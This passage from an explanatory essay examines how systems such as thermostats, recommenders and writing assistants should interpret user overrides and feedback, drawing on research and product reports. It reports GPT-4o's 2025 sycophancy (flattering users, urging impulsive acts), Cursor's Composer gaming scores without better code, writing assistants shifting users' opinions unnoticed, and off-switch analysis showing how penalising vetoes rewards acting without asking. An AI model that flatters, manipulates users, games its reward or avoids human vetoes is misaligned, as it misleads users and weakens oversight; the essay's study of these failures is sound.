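A related problem occurred in ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it says they can also favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that all the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

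OpenAI's account is good evidence that the ratings contributed, but it doesn't compare versions of the update with and without the new reward, so it can't show how much they contributed. Willison (2025) quotes the company's earlier, broader explanation, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the user trial was poorly suited to catching it because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI has since promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million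 people who then used ChatGPT each week.

Replacing ratings with behaviour doesn't remove the problem, since Cursor's Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores without writing better code.

### When a writing assistant changes the writer's mind

Better evidence about influence on real people comes from experiments with writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. For half of those with an assistant, the researchers had set it to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad. They did not tell the participants about this setting.

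People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted posts written in under 160 seconds by an average of 0.38, but they also shifted posts that took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so most weren't just accepting suggestions until they had enough words.

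Few people noticed the bias. Of those whose assistant was biased towards their own view, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant was biased against it. However, Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong. They also measured opinions in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether the change in opinion lasted.

Two newer experiments with a total of 2,582 people had similar results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the same paper, found that their writing did too. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered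 the paper's publication in March 2026. The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how an assistant's suggestions affect what people write, by replaying 19 people's writing sessions to them and analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began to evaluate suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, yet they felt fully in control. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this correlation could arise because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. But if suggestions do influence writers' ideas, a writer can reject the assistant's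 sentence and still write her own version of it, which a log would record as a rejection followed by original work.

An accepted draft can therefore mean that the user already agreed with it, that she came to agree while using the assistant, or that she didn't mind it enough to change it. If the favourable assistant turned nobody against social media, the survey results suggest that about ten of every 45 people who approved of social media after using the assistant did so because of it. They may all have been sincere, but a system that stored their approval as a lasting preference and wrote the next draft to match could strengthen an opinion it had created.

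A laboratory study suggests that people can also change simple judgements to match an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, but in only 0.3% of those where it agreed. A system that recorded only the final answers would count the changes made after a disagreement as agreement with the AI.

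### Why a low override rate is a poor target

A company might respond to complaints by training its system to minimise overrides. The override rate falls when the product improves, but also when the controls get harder to find, or when people give up, leave or come to accept what the system does. Training the system to minimise the rate doesn't favour improving the product over these other outcomes.

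*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why a system meant to help someone has an incentive to let that person stop it. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −3. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Switching itself off is also worth 0. If she can veto the action and always judges correctly, she will allow it when it is worth 2 and stop it when it is worth −3, so the expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

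If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, she will sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one. The value of letting her decide is then

$$0.6 \times 2(1-e) - 0.4 \times 3e = 1.2 - 2.4e$$

With an error rate of 10%, it is 0.96. At 50%, it is zero, because her decision is no better than a coin toss.

Whether the robot should let her decide also depends on its confidence. If it is 95% sure that the action is worth 2, acting immediately is worth 1.75 on average, and letting her decide is better only if she makes mistakes less than about 7% of the time. An overconfident system will therefore ignore people it should listen to. Sometimes a system should ignore a person. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results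 to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have.

The robot in this game learns from vetoes. If the human makes mistakes 10% of the time, a veto raises the probability that the action is bad from 40% to 86%. If a designer also subtracts a penalty $k$ for every veto, the robot's score for letting an accurate human decide becomes $1.2 - 0.4k$, because she vetoes 40% of proposals. When $k$ is more than 3, the robot scores higher by acting without asking, although its actions are then worth less to her. Training a writing assistant to minimise edit distance, one of the methods described earlier, carries a similar risk if the assistant can make its drafts harder to edit.

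If an app update halves the number of thermostat overrides, a system that penalises overrides will score this as an improvement, while one that treats them as information about users' preferences has to account for the possibility that the update just made overriding harder.

The game assumes that a veto takes no effort and that the human's preferences are fixed. If the robot could instead persuade her to value every action at 2, she would stop vetoing, and the override rate would fall from 40% to zero. The value of letting her decide, measured by her original preferences, would also fall from 1.2 to zero.

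## How can a system check what a signal meant before acting on it?

A system that treats an override as information still has to work out which explanation is right. It can wait for more evidence, run a small experiment, compare the override with a clearer signal, or ask the user. Each option generally demands more of users than the one before.

### Waiting for a repeat

Suppose someone turns her thermostat up from 19 to 21 degrees one evening, and the change is equally likely to reflect a lasting preference or a one-off need. If it is lasting, she will make the same change the next evening with probability 0.8. If it was a one-off, the probability is 0.1. When she does repeat it, Bayes' rule gives

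$$P(\text{lasting} \mid \text{one repeat}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.89$$

| What has happened since the first change | Probability that it is lasting | Probability that she wants 21 the next evening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| No repeat the next evening | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| One repeat | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Two repeats in a row | 0.985 | 0.79 |

The last column assumes that she turns the dial up whenever she wants 21 degrees, so it leaves out evenings when she is cold but doesn't bother to adjust the dial.

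If being too cold and being too warm are equally unpleasant, the system should keep the temperature at 19 for the second evening, because she is slightly more likely to want that. Waiting for another change then does little harm. But if being cold is twice as bad for her, the system should raise the temperature whenever the probability that she wants 21 is above one in three, so it should act after a single change. Some signals, such as pressing an emergency stop, should always take effect the first time.

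Acting early also spoils the test. Once the thermostat is at 21, she has no reason to turn it up, and the log will show no adjustment whether she likes the new setting or just can't be bothered to lower it.

Repeats are also weaker evidence when they share a passing cause. In *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation*, Ge and Ho (2017) found from over 60,000 American smart thermostats that people's indoor temperature preferences adapt to small changes in the weather. Suppose a week of cold weather is a third possibility, as likely as either of the other two, and would make her turn the dial up with probability 0.8 each evening. After two repeats, the probability of a lasting preference is then only 0.50. The system would have to wait for the weather to change to tell the two apart. Waiting still wouldn't distinguish a lasting preference from a habit or a belief in the valve theory, because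 both can produce the same override all year.

Nest thermostats use a version of this check. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains that a new thermostat adds every change to its schedule, but later a change must occur on more than one day to have an effect. Using every early change makes sense for a device that starts with no schedule, but it gives great weight to the first week, when some owners are just trying out the dial.

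A product can also wait too long to act on a signal. Nest's *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a user who first set the temperature to 72 degrees Fahrenheit at 9 a.m. and some weeks later repeatedly turned it down to 69. The old algorithm would have missed the change, but the redesigned one learned it. In a six-week trial, half of the participants got the new algorithm and half unknowingly kept the old one. Those with the new algorithm changed the temperature 8% less often (30.7 times against 33.3) and edited their schedules 31% less often. A fall in overrides is usually ambiguous, but harder-to-use controls can't explain this one because both groups had the same controls. However, Nest ran the trial itself and didn't report the number of participants or a margin of error.

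### Changing something at random

A system can learn more by varying its own behaviour. If it picks each user's default at random, the groups that get each default will be similar on average, so any difference between their final choices must come from the default.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what such an experiment can establish through the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. In the example, 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out.

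The informative customers are those who go against the default. Under the first policy 40% opt in, and under the second 35% opt out. If a default only pulls people towards it, these customers would have made the same choice under either policy. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 40/75, or 53%, of them want to share their data.

The other 25% accept whatever they are given, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. Depending on what they want, the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be from 40% to 65%. Assuming that they resemble the rest would be risky. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that the employees most easily swayed by the default were more likely to prefer enrolling. If some people reject any default out of contrariness, the range in the advertising example widens to between 5% and 100%.

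Varying the effort of choosing can reveal what some of the passive customers want. Goldin and Reck suggest making some people memorise a ten-digit number, which leaves them less attention for the decision. A designer could instead make choosing easier by moving the thermostat control from an awkward menu to the home screen for a random half of users. People who override only when the control is that easy to reach have shown a preference that the menu had hidden. A recommender can apply the same logic by swapping the positions of two songs, as in the correction for position bias described earlier.

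None of these checks detects a mistake that people make under every condition. For example, someone who believes the valve theory will turn the dial to 25 whether the default is 19 or 21.

*Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* reports on a randomised trial in an office building over six weeks in winter. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the settings that employees chose by 0.38°C on average. If employees had firm preferences and could adjust the thermostats without effort, the default wouldn't have affected their choices. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the trial were less affected, so their settings are better evidence of what they like.

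In *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, Nelson-Poteet (2025) varied both the default temperature and the effort of resisting it in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware. Students could set the temperature up to 3 degrees Fahrenheit above or below the standard setting. In some rooms, building staff remotely reset the thermostat to the coldest option from the start. In others, they began at the standard setting and lowered the default by a degree each week. They reset the thermostats either every weekday or twice a week, and left a control group alone.

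In the first week, rooms with the coldest default averaged about 2.8 degrees below the standard setting, while rooms with the standard default averaged 0.4 to 1.0 below it, a gap of about two degrees between similar students. Staff reset some rooms about 20 times in four weeks, but students in those rooms made only about four manual changes. The settings stayed low for the two weeks after the resets stopped. A learning thermostat could easily have inferred from all this that the students were content, but some told Nelson-Poteet that they had kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it.

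The experiment also shows the ethical limits of such checks. The university's review board approved it, but residents learned about it only afterwards. The researchers abandoned an earlier pilot in warm weather after a week because so many students complained about their room temperature. A company that wants to experiment like this should ask for consent in advance, keep the variations small and stop when people object. It shouldn't randomly vary a frail person's heating or make a drug alert easier to miss. Making overriding easier for a random group is also kinder than making it harder. People who know that a default is random may no longer treat it as a recommendation, so the company should interpret the results carefully, but it shouldn't keep the experiment secret to avoid this problem.

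### Comparing behaviour with a clearer signal

Most products receive a few signals that are much less ambiguous than the rest. The method mentioned earlier, from Milli, Belli and Hardt's *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), uses one of these signals, called an *anchor*, to interpret the rest. Their study covered notifications in which Twitter recommended a tweet. Users could open the tweet, reply to it, share it or linger on it, and a few clicked "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody clicks this on a notification they value.

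That assumption leads to a simple formula. If a complaint means a click on "See less often", then

$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{behaviour, not valued})}$$

Suppose people complain about 1% of the notifications they don't value. If they complain about 0.2% of the notifications they replied to, then they valued 80% of those and didn't value the other 20%.

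The denominator is hard to estimate because Twitter can't observe which notifications people didn't value. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, on the rough assumption that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

The denominator, which is the share of unwanted notifications that people complain about, can also differ between behaviours. People often open a notification to find out whether they want the tweet, and complain only then. Suppose people complain about 2% of the unwanted notifications they open, and about 0.7% of all the notifications they open. Dividing 0.7% by 2% gives the right estimate, which is that 35% of the opened notifications were unwanted. A model that used a 1% complaint rate for all unwanted notifications, opened or not, would get 70%, and would wrongly treat opening a notification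 as a sign of dislike.

Milli and colleagues encountered this problem in three days of Twitter data. The table shows their estimates of the probability that a user valued a notification, starting from 0.5, before and after accounting for people opening tweets to judge them.

| What the user did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
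| Clicked on a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The final model also learned to use combinations of behaviour. A long stay in the app gave a probability of 0.91 if the user had opened a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.64 if the user had clicked inside the app, presumably because that user was already there.

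Almost the only evidence for these figures is that they look sensible. The researchers kept the model whose results matched their expectations, and they didn't compare its estimates with what users said they valued. They note that people sometimes reply in anger, so 0.93 for a reply looks high. The anchor may also fail for users who reject things they like to get more variety. Choosing an anchor takes research into why people act as they do. For example, Milli and colleagues decided against the "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

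A short survey can also serve as an anchor. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms asked users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict the answers for everyone else. Because a platform chooses at random whom to ask, the answers don't come mainly from people who tend to give feedback unprompted, although users can still ignore the question.

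The predictions are weak. One platform reported that their typical correlation with people's actual answers was about 0.2, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. That is far too little to judge what one person thought of one post, but the predictions can still improve a ranking of millions of posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

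Survey answers also depend on the wording. Participants reported that "worth your time" sets a low bar, and that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives as answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

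Rare complaints can be as useful as surveys. Facebook users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, but when the company used the negative reactions to predict dislikes and ranked posts accordingly, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

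A company can also choose survey questions whose answers match its existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms experimented with wordings to find such questions. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way may mostly confirm what the company already believed.

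### Asking the user

A system can ask users why they did something, which their behaviour rarely reveals. Yang and Newman suggested minimising the effort for users through *exception flagging*, where the thermostat learns from changes by default and users mark only the ones it should ignore. The father whose Nest kept cooling the house after his daughter's visit could have pressed a button meaning "do not learn from this".

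Yang and Newman didn't test the idea, and they saw two difficulties with it. People may not know at the time that a change is an exception. They may find it easier to tell afterwards, but it isn't clear when a thermostat should ask them.

If people can flag a change as one-off, an unflagged change is informative only if they use the flag. If lasting and one-off changes are equally common and people flag 90% of the one-off ones, an unflagged change is lasting with probability 0.91. The probability falls to 0.67 if they flag half, and to 0.51 if they flag 5%, compared with 0.50 if there were no flag.

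Experience with other controls suggests that the last case is the most realistic. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, who said that 1% or 2% of users touch such controls. But one platform at the workshop had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent.

Low use of a setting doesn't prove that people don't care about it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, then by Goldin and Reck's reasoning, between 0.72% and 35% of people prefer hidden counts.

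A system can instead ask the user whether a change is lasting. In the thermostat example, the best guess about the next evening is wrong 45% of the time after the first change. If she answers truthfully, the error falls to 15%. After one repeat, her answer would cut the error only from 28% to 19%, and after two repeats by about one percentage point. Asking therefore helps most early on, when there are also the most passing changes to ask about. A thermostat that asked after every change would soon annoy people, as the hourly notifications did in the Californian trial. It could reasonably ask only when a change is large, or when the user has repeated it on some occasions but not others.

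The kind of question also matters. In an experiment in Milli's thesis, a system chose between asking for a demonstration or a comparison of two options. Demonstrations worked better at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. A new thermostat might therefore ask its owner to set the temperature for an ideal evening, and months later ask whether she prefers 20 or 21 degrees.

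People's answers can mislead too. In Nest's 2014 trial, 36% of the participants who kept the old algorithm said they preferred the "new" one, even though they had never received it. Among those who did receive it, 46% preferred it. Without the comparison group, Nest might have attributed the full 46% to the new algorithm.

Users can also correct an inference if they can see it. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes three modes. In "Automatic", the thermostat changes the schedule and tells the owner. In "Suggestions", it proposes a change that the owner can accept or reject. In "Off", it does neither. The thermostat also shows a message when it is learning from an adjustment, which fits a Microsoft guideline that products should tell people how their actions will affect the product's later behaviour. Owners can edit the schedule itself, but to remove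 what the thermostat has learned about their preferences they have to erase all of it, and they can't undo that.

Assistants that store preferences in words could offer finer control. If a writing assistant has noted "informal, agendas as lists", its user can delete the second half and keep the first. The seminar-planning assistant described earlier works like this, though few people have tried it. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop hoped that people would one day tell a recommender what they want, but doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. If few people open their profile, an unchanged entry is weak evidence that the user agrees with it, as is an untouched thermostat schedule.

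### Acting while still unsure

A system often has to act before these checks are conclusive. In that case, it can choose an action that will do little harm if its interpretation of the signal is wrong.

One option is for the thermostat to make a small change. If there is a 45% chance that she wants 21 degrees and a 55% chance that she wants 19, it could try 19.9. This roughly halves the expected discomfort compared with 19 if discomfort grows with the square of the error, but it is slightly worse than 19 if discomfort grows in proportion to the error. Nest's early trials give another reason for caution, because users were unhappy when the thermostat chose a temperature they had never set. Google still limits Auto-Schedule to temperatures that someone in the home has chosen at least once.

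Small changes can also add up without anyone objecting. In the OECD trial, lowering the default by 1 degree reduced people's chosen settings by more than lowering it by 2 degrees did. A thermostat that moved a little each week and treated a lack of overrides as approval could end up far from any temperature the owner wanted. It should limit the total change from the last setting the owner chose, and let the owner restore that setting with one tap.

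A user has to notice a change to reverse it. An assistant that opens an email draft with "Hi" instead of "Dear" risks little, because the writer will see it before sending. A recommender that stops offering jazz is harder to correct, because the listener may never notice what is missing. The recommender could instead play an occasional jazz song.

A system should at first apply what it learns from a single signal narrowly. If a user overrides a setting on a Tuesday evening in January, that is evidence about winter evenings, perhaps only about Tuesdays. The system can apply the change more broadly as the user makes similar changes at other times. It can also let learned settings expire unless later behaviour supports them.

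A system should keep what it learns about one person in her profile and report faults that affect everyone to the developers. Counting complaints is a poor way to tell the two apart, because some users report or block content to influence what others see. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that cap the weight of such signals. Facebook found that negative reactions from diverse users identified low-quality accounts well. Personal taste is a less likely explanation when people who usually disagree all object to the same thing.

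### An override, a skip and an edited draft

When someone turns the heating up from 19°C to 21°C at 19:40, the thermostat should obey for the evening and leave tomorrow's schedule alone, unless cold would be dangerous for someone in the home. It should log whether she turns the dial back down once the room is warm. If the override recurs, and she has agreed to small experiments, the thermostat could start heating to 19°C half an hour earlier on randomly chosen evenings. If she overrides less on those evenings, she probably wanted warmth sooner rather than a higher temperature. If she overrides just as often, the thermostat can propose 21°C for winter evenings and ask whether that suits the whole household.

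When a listener skips a song after four seconds, only a small response is justified. The service can leave the song out for the rest of the session and try it again on another day, at a randomly chosen point in the playlist. A second skip is stronger evidence that she dislikes it if she lets the songs around it play. The service can estimate how much stronger by checking how often similar skips come before a thumbs-down among listeners who use both. One skipped song doesn't justify interrupting her with a question, but if she presses thumbs-down, the service could ask whether she means the song or the band and let her answer with one tap.

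The assistant should first separate the user's edits to the Priya email, as with the doctors' notes. It should learn nothing about style from the change to Thursday, which came from a phone call it had no access to. The wrong time came from misreading the calendar, which the developers should fix for everyone. The assistant can use "Hi Priya" immediately in the next draft to Priya, but it shouldn't use the same informal greeting in a letter to the landlord. For the agenda, it could use a list in some drafts and a sentence in others, and see which the user changes. If she turns the sentences into lists and leaves the lists alone, it can save "agendas as lists" where she can read and delete it. If thousands of other users also cut "I hope this finds you well", the developers should probably remove it from the standard draft.
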